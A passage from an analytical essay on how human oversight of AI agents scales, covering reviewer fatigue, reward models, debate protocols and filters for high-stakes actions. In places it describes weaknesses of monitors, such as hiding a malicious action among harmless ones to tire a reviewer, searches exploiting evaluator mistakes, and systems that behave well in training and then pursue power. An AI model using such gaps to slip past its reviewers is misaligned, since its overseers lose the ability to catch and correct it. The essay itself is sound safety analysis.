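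However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. The merge rate is less informative once reviewers approve more changes without comment, and the share of changes reversed can stay low because the total has grown. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Most changes to a company's code are also easy to undo once someone notices the fault, so a low rate of reversals is little evidence of whether it is safe to skip the questions for high-stakes actions, which can't be undone.

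## Do human reviewers stay reliable under that load?

A firm that hires enough reviewers may still get poor reviews, because people can read carefully for only so long. Each question about a routine action uses attention that reviewers may need later for a dangerous one, so past some point, asking more questions can let more harm through.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrates how load can make reviewers less reliable by comparing two guards for the same coding agent. A guard is software that either allows an action or escalates it to a person. One guard escalates five actions a day, and its reviewer reads each one. The other escalates 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, its reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and may approve a malicious action as well. Turan suggests that most people would still call the second guard safer, because a person checks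 more of what the agent does.

The quieter guard is better in this comparison only if it escalates the right five actions, because the careful reviewer never sees a dangerous action that the guard allows by itself.

### Can a guard pick out the dangerous actions?

To measure how well a guard chooses, Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Some were ambiguous, such as installing a software package, some disguised a destructive command, and some looked alarming but did no harm. Turan judged 42 of the actions safe, 52 in need of a person's approval, and 31 dangerous enough to block. A language model, helped by fixed rules, then scored the risk of each action from 0 to 100.

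The guard did badly on this set because it had to escalate nearly every safe action to catch every dangerous one. Turan treated allowing one of the 31 worst actions as 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, and at that ratio, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. A lower ratio would justify fewer escalations.

The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model play three reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance) and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

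This comparison shows how much one model's labels change with its instructions, since no human took part. Human colleagues might agree with each other more or less than the three did. But the three mostly disagreed about how much risk to accept, and people differ on that too.

### A model of fatigue, and a measurement

Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires. The chance of catching a dangerous action on the *n*th review is

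max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one until only a 20% chance remains. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action on the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. The table gives Turan's results for three capacities.

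| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action did worse than escalating selectively at every capacity. Selective escalation helps because the actions the guard skips are safer than average, even with a guard this weak. Skipping actions at random would let more harm through, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five.

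An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, with a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalated 26% of them, the reviewer did not tire until the attacker had added about 100. This assumes that the more permissive guard still escalates the malicious action.

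Turan measured the guard's risk scores but assumed the reviewers' fatigue. Turan acknowledges that the benefit of escalating less follows directly from that assumption, and calls for a study of human reviewers. The fatigue formula also has no term for rest, so it describes one long shift better than a working week.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

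The decline supports Turan's view that load makes reviewers worse. But Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Most of the failure was therefore present before fatigue had much time to build up, and limiting the number of prompts would not fix it.

The testers may have cared less than they would have with their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may pay more attention to plans, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

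### What developers check and what they skip

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers put in most of their effort before and after the agent worked. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never do, agreed on a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones. Afterwards, they reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning.

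How closely they reviewed the result depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line that would join a larger system. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four common shortcuts:

- Developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
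- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer released a feature in a programming language that had been new to him a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A record of that review would show full coverage, but he admitted that he didn't know the language well enough to judge the code.

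The developers took shortcuts because they found it harder to follow code they hadn't written, and because they felt they had to reread everything after each correction in case the agent had changed other parts. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, but did not measure how many faults the shortcuts let through.

The study covered only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All were experienced users, mostly at firms with generous budgets. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to review the result instead of watching the agent work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the findings may not apply to how people oversee agents that now work for much longer.

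### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people, because it analyses millions of interactions with the company's models. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

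The rise in automatic approval could mean that people have stopped checking because nothing has gone wrong so far, or that they have learned which moments need their attention and stopped spending effort on the rest. The rise in interruptions favors the second explanation, since someone who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt.

But interruptions might rise even if attention stayed the same. People who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, but once they switch to automatic approval, they can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from users who always wanted more automation and took time to set it up. The Decoder wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

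These rates don't show how many harmful actions people stopped or missed, so they don't support one explanation over the other. Interrupting is also a weaker safeguard than reviewing a plan in advance, because it may come too late to stop a high-stakes action.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

Even a reviewer who could stay alert may have little reason to. As an AI makes fewer errors, it costs more to motivate someone to look for them. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the business school's publication Knowledge at Wharton.

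Suppose that reading an action carefully costs a reviewer effort worth $1 and always catches an error, while approving it unread costs nothing and catches none. The firm pays the reviewer a fee for every action that turns out right. If the AI makes an error in one action out of ten, careful reading raises the chance of earning the fee from 90% to 100%, so the fee must be at least $10 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI makes an error in one action out of 1,000, the fee must be at least $1,000, and the firm pays it for every action, including the 999 that the AI got right by itself.

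Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If the AI makes an error with probability *p* and pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p* as *p* falls. More elaborate pay rules might slow this growth, but no rule that depends only on whether the final results are correct can stop it.

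At these prices a firm may sensibly give up on review. Suppose one action in 1,000 contains an error, and each uncaught error does $100,000 of damage. Careful reading then prevents an average of $100 of damage per action for $1 of effort, but the firm would have to pay $1,000 per action to get it. At that error rate, the fee is worth paying only if an error costs more than $1 million. Knowledge at Wharton lists what a rational manager might do instead: adopt less AI, trust it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which a better algorithm can lower the combined performance of person and machine, because the person makes less effort.

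The paradox depends on how the firm pays reviewers. If it paid them $1,000 for each error they caught and nothing otherwise, reviews would cost it an average of only $1 per action. But a reviewer who read 500 actions a month would earn nothing in about six months out of ten, and few people would accept that.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If one action in 20 contains a planted error and catching it earns the reviewer $20, careful reading is worth at least $1 per action, however rarely the AI fails. The firm has to know the right answer to each planted case and make the planted cases hard to distinguish from real work. Yin and colleagues tested their method only with simulated workers who respond to pay exactly as the theory predicts, so they haven't shown that real people would respond the same way.

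The argument also assumes reviewers weigh only money against effort. Professional pride or fear of dismissal might keep some reviewers careful for less pay. But higher pay may not make an exhausted reviewer more careful.

### Does overseeing AI erode the skills it needs?

Rest can relieve fatigue, but a reviewer may also lose skills over months of relying on AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

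Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents has the same effect. People who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or solve problems themselves, and newcomers may never acquire the expertise. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on the approvals of tired reviewers, the agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which weakens review further.

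*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence is indirect. One study it cites found signs of lost skill in doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, but the study was observational and can't exclude every other cause. Another found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which doesn't show that they became worse at judging an AI's work. The paper also relies on personal accounts by people who found overseeing AI dull or difficult. None of these sources compares how well the same people review agents before and after months of doing it. The interview study is not fully independent support, since Passi is an author of both papers.

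*The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out the loss of skill as a formula. It assumes that people learn by diagnosing an AI's failures and forget when they leave the work to the AI. To keep their skill steady, they must stay actively engaged in at least this share of cases:

γ/(φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast they forget. If people forget a tenth as fast as they learn, they have to engage with half of all cases when the AI fails in 10% of them, and with 91% when it fails in 1%.

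This result depends heavily on how much people learn from checking work that turns out to be correct. *The Institutional Window* points out that the required share still rises with reliability unless people learn as much from these checks as from failures. But if they learn half as much, the required share in the same example rises only from about 15% to 17%, so the danger is much smaller, provided that people actually check.

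Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks, and planted errors to detect when a reviewer has stopped noticing mistakes. These measures would help against fatigue even if the long-term loss of skill turns out to be modest. They also make review more expensive, because the firm pays reviewers for hours when they aren't reviewing.

### What truthful answers would change

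Much of the effort the developers described goes into checking whether an answer is true. A truthful reporter would remove that work. The developers could ask whether the agent had followed its plan, or whether its latest correction had changed anything else, without rereading the code. If the reporter could tell them whether the code ever gives a wrong result, they would no longer have to treat passing tests as a substitute for correctness. An expert who had lost the skill to trace a fault could still learn that it existed.

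The overseer would still have to choose the questions. That requires knowing what could go wrong in a particular field, so loss of skill would remain a problem. A tired overseer who asked only whether the diamond was still on its pedestal would get a true answer and miss the injured watchman.

Someone would also have to read the answers. In Anthropic's study, 86% of the testers approved the dangerous command even though it was on their screens, so they were not deceived. A reporter might have helped many of them, because "This will delete the customer database" is easier to understand than the command that does it, but it would not help someone who had stopped reading. For a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, software could check the answers and refuse any plan that gets an unacceptable one.

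People may also read an answer and give it too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026), participants under-responded to an AI's predictions, largely because they were too sure of their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Those predictions could be wrong, and people might rely more on a reporter they knew to be truthful, but they would then have less reason to think about what they had failed to ask.

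Truthful answers would not settle disagreements about acceptable risk either. If the reporter says that a command will discard two days of unsaved work, a cautious reviewer may refuse the command while a pragmatic one allows it. The firm would have to decide how much risk to accept and tell its reviewers, or its verdicts would depend on who was on duty.

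## Can one human judgement cover many actions?

The firm with 1,000 agents needed 833 reviewers because a person questioned every action. In Christiano and colleagues' SmartVault, people judge only some of the predicted outcomes. A model learns to predict their judgements, and the search uses that model to score all the other plans. One judgement can therefore affect the scores of millions of plans that no person sees.

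### Eighty-three hours of judging

Suppose the vault's owner wants a learned evaluator, a model trained to predict the overseer's verdicts. The system generates 2,000 plans and predicts a video of each outcome. The overseer watches each video, asks the reporter five questions at 30 seconds each, and records a verdict. At 2.5 minutes a plan, this takes about 83 hours. The developer then trains the evaluator on the videos, answers and verdicts.

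After that, scoring a plan takes no human time. The system predicts the outcome, software asks the reporter the same five questions, and the evaluator scores the plan from the video and the answers. The search compares as many plans as the computing budget allows, and the system carries out the best one. If the evaluator scores a million plans, the 83 hours come to 0.3 seconds of human time per plan. Reviewers at the firm with 1,000 agents would spend 83 hours on every six minutes of the agents' work.

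The evaluator needs the reporter's answers because the video alone can't distinguish a fake diamond from the real one.

### Oversight as a limited budget

The idea of rationing human judgement is older than the SmartVault. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning, including how to train a system when its objective is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". Researchers now call this problem scalable oversight. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that people often automate a task so that nobody has to watch it. As a remedy, it describes letting the AI learn by doing the task, with only occasional expert feedback.

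A year after *Concrete Problems*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this could work. They trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip they preferred, which took three to five seconds per pair. A reward model, which is a learned evaluator used for training, then gave each moment of behavior a score. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the total scores of two clips, the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers clip A is

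e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

By this formula, people prefer a clip that scores one point higher about 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher about 95% of the time. Training adjusted the scores to fit these estimates to people's choices, allowing for a 10% chance that a person had answered at random. Meanwhile, the agent learned by trial and error to earn high scores.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behavior, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About 700 comparisons were enough for the robots to do nearly as well as robots trained on the true score for each task. The Atari agents got more mixed results from 5,500 comparisons. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour, although nobody had written a formula for scoring a backflip.

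Christiano, Leike and colleagues thought that reducing the amount of human judging further would save little. Five hours of judging cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computation in an Atari experiment. But these judgements were quick and needed no expertise. Judging a complicated plan takes longer, and a mistake can do more harm.

### Plans unlike the ones people judged

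An evaluator learns from the plans that people have judged, and it may be wrong about other kinds of plan. In one test, Christiano, Leike and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, when the agents were still clumsy. As the agents improved, they began to behave in ways that the comparisons didn't cover. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, and the agents maximized that part. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

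The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent learns. In their main experiments, they collected human comparisons throughout training, but the number per step fell by about half each time the total number of steps doubled. On such a schedule, each doubling of the agent's experience needs about the same number of new judgements. If each doubling takes 500 judgements at 2.5 minutes each, or about 21 hours, then going from a million plans to a billion takes about ten doublings and 208 hours. The human time keeps growing, but much more slowly than the number of plans.

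That schedule worked for agents that each practised a single task. If a firm's agents start trading shares after a year of writing software, the firm may need thousands of new judgements at once, even if the agents have produced few plans. Christiano and colleagues expect a similar problem with the predictor, which developers may have to train in rounds on more and more sophisticated plans. The overseer could judge some plans from each round so that the evaluator's training keeps up with the predictor's.

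Someone also has to notice when a plan is of a new kind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained three reward models on different selections of the same data, and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. They call this method crude, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random. Three evaluators trained on similar judgements can also give the same wrong answer, and then there is no disagreement to reveal the mistake. Random checks by a person could catch some of these cases.

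### How a search finds the evaluator's mistakes

Even if the plans stay similar, a search makes rare mistakes matter more. Suppose one candidate plan in 10,000 is harmful but scores higher than any good plan. A search that compares ten plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. The chance is about 10% with 1,000 plans and more than 99.99% with 100,000. The search over 100,000 plans would therefore choose a harmful one almost every time, even with an evaluator that is right about 99.99% of plans.

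Truthful answers remove some of these mistakes. If the reporter's answer is that a plan will injure someone, software can reject the plan whatever its score. The remaining mistakes involve outcomes nobody asked about and cases where the evaluator has to weigh one acceptable outcome against another.

The overseer could question the winning plan before the system carries it out. Each refusal would also become a new training example of the kind of plan the evaluator overrates. But questioning every winner takes 2.5 minutes for each plan the system carries out, and the evaluator was meant to save that time. The developer could instead make the search compare fewer plans, but then it would also find fewer of the best ones, and a competitor with a larger search might do better.

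A practical search would probably contain other learned models, such as one that predicts which plans are worth exploring. Christiano and colleagues leave these out of the SmartVault for simplicity, but say that in practice they would want to elicit the knowledge of each one.

### Training a new system on the scores

A developer may want to avoid the search by training a system that already acts as the overseer would wish. Christiano and colleagues describe a plan for this using an imaginary AI called Cakey, which learns by baking cakes and receiving a score for each. Once Cakey is clever enough, it seizes power and forces people to give its cakes top marks. To get Cakey's abilities without this outcome, the developer gives a person, helped by AI, access to everything Cakey would have learned, which a truthful reporter translates into human terms. The person scores predicted futures by asking,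 roughly, whether people stay safe and keep their options open. The developer then distils this slow process into a reward model, meaning a model trained to reproduce its scores, and uses that model to train a new AI.

The reward model can guide a search or train a system directly. In a search, it scores each plan before the system carries it out. In direct training, it scores behavior only until training ends. The trained system then acts without review, which saves the time and computation of scoring each action.

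Christiano and colleagues concede that even if every step of the plan works perfectly, the new system may behave well in training and catastrophically afterwards. For example, it might earn high scores in training, then pursue power of its own once in use. They expect the methods that produce a truthful reporter to help with this problem, because in both cases the developer has to favor an honest model over another that does equally well in training.

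The simplest precaution is to keep the evaluator running after training and have it score each plan the new system proposes. This uses computation but no human time. The evaluator can still make mistakes, and a system trained to get high scores from it may have learned to exploit them.

### Approving a whole plan or a standing policy

An overseer can also save time by judging several actions together. In the earlier example, an agent's 20 actions belonged to one plan, and questioning the plan instead of each action cut the review from 50 minutes to 7.5 minutes.

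The 2017 experiments by Christiano, Leike and colleagues give some evidence about how many actions one judgement should cover. People needed a while to understand what was happening even in a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took rose roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Grouping actions therefore saves the time it takes to understand the situation, but may save little more if the overseer still has to follow every step. Question-based review might save more, because the overseer can ask about the outcome and ignore most of the steps.

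A verdict on a whole plan is also less useful for training an evaluator. If the overseer refuses a plan of 20 actions, the evaluator doesn't learn which action was at fault. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites evidence from mathematics that feedback on each step of a model's reasoning can work better than feedback on the final result alone.

A standing policy goes further than a plan because it covers actions that nobody has proposed yet. The vault's owner might approve the rule "lock the outer doors whenever someone is on the roof" and never review that response again. But the reporter answers questions about particular predicted futures, and the rule applies to many. The overseer has to think of the situations that matter, such as a fire or a watchman on the roof, and ask what the rule would lead to in each. It is safer to approve the rule only for situations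 like those tested and use an automatic filter that takes little compute to send the rest to the overseer.

Plans can also change after approval, because a realistic system observes the results of its actions and replans. If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of a surprise that forces a new plan, only about 67% of plans run to the end as approved. At 5%, about 36% do. The original approval becomes meaningless if no one reviews the revisions, but reviewing every revision would use up some of the reviewing time saved by approving whole plans.

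The learned evaluator can score a revised plan without using human time, and the system can send the plan to a person only if the score falls or an answer from the reporter changes. Software can also pause the plan when the real footage differs from the predictor's forecast of what the camera should show.

### AI systems that choose the questions

An AI system could question the reporter in the overseer's place, asking hundreds of questions and showing the overseer only the answer most likely to change the verdict. If the overseer spent 30 seconds on that answer instead of 2.5 minutes on five answers, the firm with 1,000 agents would need 167 reviewers at a time instead of 833. If the overseer also reviewed plans of 20 actions instead of single actions, nine reviewers would be enough.

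The AI can miss an important question, just as a human overseer can. One remedy is to train a second AI to look for objections, rewarding it when the overseer agrees with one. Christiano and colleagues suggest such a critic for checking the labels that train the reporter. They accept that it will often leave people too unsure to give any verdict, as long as enough confident verdicts remain. They also suspect that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could make a person doubt anything. When people are unsure about a training example, it can simply be discarded, but the same doubt during review could block a useful plan.

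Some evidence suggests that an unreliable AI helper can still be useful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people a chat assistant that made mistakes and asked them to answer exam questions in many subjects and questions about long texts they had little time to read. People with the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues also define scalable oversight differently, as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. By that definition, the overseer may lack ability as well as time, so more hours might not be enough.

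### How few human judgements can settle a debate?

If two AI systems argue about a plan, the overseer may need to settle only the point they disagree on. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved a limit on how many human judgements this takes in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). One debater writes out a complete argument, step by step. The other looks for a mistake and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

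Suppose people could settle a question by following written instructions for *T* steps, some of which call for a human judgement on a text of length *l*. Suppose also that the same text always gets the same judgement. Then there is a debate with these properties:

- An honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.
- The honest debater's work grows no faster than *T* log *T*.
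- The judge's work grows no faster than *l* log *T*.
- The number of human judgements is constant, so it doesn't grow with *T*.

This version requires cross-examination, in which the debaters and the judge can question separate copies of each debater that can't coordinate their answers.

People don't always give the same answer, so a second theorem treats each human judgement as random. The number *K* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to these judgements. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than *K*δ. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeated debates can widen the gap. The number of human judgements grows as *K*², so the theorem saves human time only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

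A constant number of judgements can still be large. In the protocol as printed, the judge estimates how people would answer the disputed question by asking it 192*d*² log 100 times, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. That is about 20 million answers even if *K* is 1. A developer would surely settle for a rougher estimate, but the theorem would then no longer guarantee the result. The version in which people always agree avoids this, because the judge only has to check the disputed step.

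Both theorems assume that a person with enough time could check the whole written argument, and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens if human judgement is wrong about some questions. They also count human judgements only in training. Once the system is in use, no person takes part, and it accepts the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw. The theorems therefore limit how many human judgements are needed to train a reliable pair of debaters, but don't show that a person can review every plan in constant time.

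### What later work changed

The 2023 protocol requires the first debater to write out the full argument. For a large software change, that would mean explaining why every piece of the code works. A debate that examines only one branch of the argument is shorter, but a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. The opponent can quickly prove that a factor exists, but may have no practical way to find which range contains it.

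*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task from finding the flaw in an argument to estimating the probability that each part of it is true. The first debater gains only by showing where an estimate is wrong, and a person judges only the final point. An honest opponent can then win on average against a false argument, using about as much computation as the first debater.

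The method may reject a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities of its parts could overturn the conclusion, so using it in review would mean rejecting some good plans. The main theorem in an earlier version was also wrong because this stability condition was defined incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation of *s* elementary operations, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough, or about 33 bits for a billion operations. But this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the number of bits doesn't show how long a person needs to understand the disputed step.

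Needing two debaters is a weakness, because debate works only if they are equally able and one is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a method that needs only one AI, provided the AI's conclusion would still hold if a small share of the answers were wrong. If that share is ε, the paper's most efficient protocol for this case needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε. The paper cites a proof that no such method works for every computation. When the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

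Safety reviews often reject a plan for a single bad answer. A plan may be acceptable only if it injures nobody, starts no fire and leaves the diamond in place. This matters less with a truthful reporter, because software can check every answer on a fixed list and people only have to decide what belongs on it.

There is less practical evidence than theory. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises experiments in which weaker language models judged stronger ones. This worked in some settings but failed when the gap in ability was too large. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. It also found no research on how people could keep up with code and experiments that AI systems produce in bulk.

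## Is it enough to question only high-stakes actions?

Debate protocols remain mostly theory, but AI companies already save human attention in a simpler way, by letting most actions go ahead and looking closely only at those that could do serious harm. For the firm with 1,000 agents, this could cut the number of reviewers from 833 to about 24. The saving depends on a filter that can identify high-stakes actions with little effort, and any it misses go ahead unquestioned.

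### When is an action worth questioning?

An overseer should question an action when

*p* × *H* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *H* is the size of the harm, *d* is the chance that review catches it, and *c* is the review cost, including delay.

Suppose five questions take $2.50 of a reviewer's time and the delay costs another $1.50, so *c* is $4. If review catches 80% of harmful actions, questioning saves money on average when *p* × *H* is more than $5. If an edit to a draft has a 1% chance of doing $20 of damage, its expected harm is 20 cents, so the overseer should let it through. If deleting a database has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a mistake, but the mistake would cost $1 million, the expected harm is $100 and the questions are worth asking.

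At these prices, an action that could do $5 million of damage is worth questioning even if the chance of harm is only slightly above one in a million. A filter can therefore sort actions mainly by how much harm they could do, which is often easier to judge than how likely the harm is. The rule also depends on how well people review. If they catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's study of testers, the expected harm must exceed about $29 for a review to pay for itself.

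Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, put a similar trade-off into a formula for the cost of running an AI agent in an office. They treat each job, such as one purchase, as a case that passes through a series of states. In some states a gate escalates the decision to a person. The expected cost of a case is

*c*_A × E[*T*] + (*c*_H − *c*_A) × Σ *D*(*s*)*G*(*s*)

A decision costs *c*_A if the agent makes it alone and *c*_H if the gate escalates it to a person. E[*T*] is the average number of decisions in a case, and *D*(*s*) is the average number of times a case passes through state *s*. *G*(*s*) is 1 if the gate escalates decisions in that state and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all states. The firm therefore pays *c*_A for every decision, plus a surcharge of *c*_H − *c*_A for each one escalated.

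Pal and Bhattacharya then add a penalty λ for each mistake the agent makes alone, so escalation is worthwhile in any state where λ times the agent's error rate exceeds *c*_H − *c*_A. This is the same decision rule, except that every mistake carries the same penalty and the reviewer is always right.

They tested the framework on a multinational company's purchasing records, which contain 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, such as recording an invoice. Their simulated agent learned from the earliest 80% of cases and always chose the most common next step. The gate escalated a decision if the state had fewer than 50 past examples, the sums of money were large, or the next step was too hard to predict. They measured unpredictability in bits, where two bits is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely steps.

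With the limit at two bits, people made an average of 2.26 decisions per case, and 49.6% of cases finished without a mistake by the agent. With a stricter limit of 1.5 bits, people made 3.02 decisions per case, and 55.6% of cases finished without a mistake. If each decision costs $4, the stricter limit adds about $3 per case, so it saves money overall if a case with a mistake costs more than about $51.

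These success rates are weak evidence of how current AI agents would perform, because the simulated agent only looked up past frequencies. Pal and Bhattacharya also counted any departure from what the company's staff had done as a mistake, although some departures might have been harmless. Their more general result is that escalating a minority of steps can delay a much larger share of cases. When they applied the two-bit gate to the full records, 72.2% of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of cases could run from start to finish without one.

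### The base-rate problem

High-stakes actions are rare, so even a good filter can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 1% of the firm's 20,000 hourly actions are high-stakes. A filter that catches 95% of them flags 190 of the 200. If it also flags 2% of the other 19,800, that adds 396 false alarms, for a total of 586 actions to review each hour. At 2.5 minutes per action, the firm needs about 24 reviewers working at once, and would want a few more to keep the queue short.

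Agents would also lose much less time. A 60-step task took three hours without review and 5.5 hours with questions about every step. With questions about only high-stakes steps, it would stop fewer than two times on average, adding about four minutes plus any wait for a free reviewer.

The table shows how the result changes with the filter and with the share of actions that are high-stakes.

| High-stakes share of actions | Share of these the filter catches | False-alarm rate | Reviews per hour | Reviewers needed | High-stakes actions unquestioned per hour |
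|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 586 | 24 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 419 | 17 | 1 |
| 5% | 95% | 2% | 1,330 | 55 | 50 |
| 1% | 99% | 10% | 2,178 | 91 | 2 |

When high-stakes actions become ten times rarer, the firm still needs 17 reviewers, because almost all the alarms are now false.

Ten unquestioned high-stakes actions an hour add up to 87,600 a year if the agents run day and night. Most high-stakes actions do no harm, since an agent that deletes a database has usually been told to. But if one in 1,000 is harmful, the filter lets through about 88 serious, irreversible harms a year, compared with about 1,750 with no review. The firm avoids 95% of the harm at 3% of the cost of questioning everything, but 88 harms a year may still be far too many.

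The assumed 1% is close to what Anthropic found in a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, where 0.8% appeared irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is sending a customer an email, so many of these actions would not have been high-stakes. A model classified the actions, and some may have been tests with no real effect.

### How to tell which actions are high-stakes

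The simplest filter is a fixed list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, an automatic check that can replace permission prompts in Claude Code. It has a list of tools that never need approval because they can't change anything, such as those for reading or searching files. Lists take almost no work to apply, but people tend to make them too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had approved general rules, such as one that allows any Python program to run. Auto mode ignores these rules because such a program can do almost anything.

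Another test is whether someone can undo the action. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a further check, because version-control software keeps earlier copies. But the same command can be reversible in one situation and not in another. Discarding changes destroys work only if nobody has saved them, and sending code to a public repository instead of a private one may permanently reveal a secret. Anthropic later gave its classifier information about unsaved work and where code was being sent so that it could tell these cases apart.

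Srikumar and Nguyen propose sorting whole deployments by risk. An agent that summarises meetings would get light monitoring, and one that checks loan applications would get much more. They say engineering budgets now drive these decisions, and compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. Sorting by deployment is easy but coarse, since the meeting agent may also have permission to send email.

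A system could also ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is safe. An agent acts over many rounds and can ask a mentor what to do. Its score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, because later rounds can't make up for a catastrophe. An agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one.

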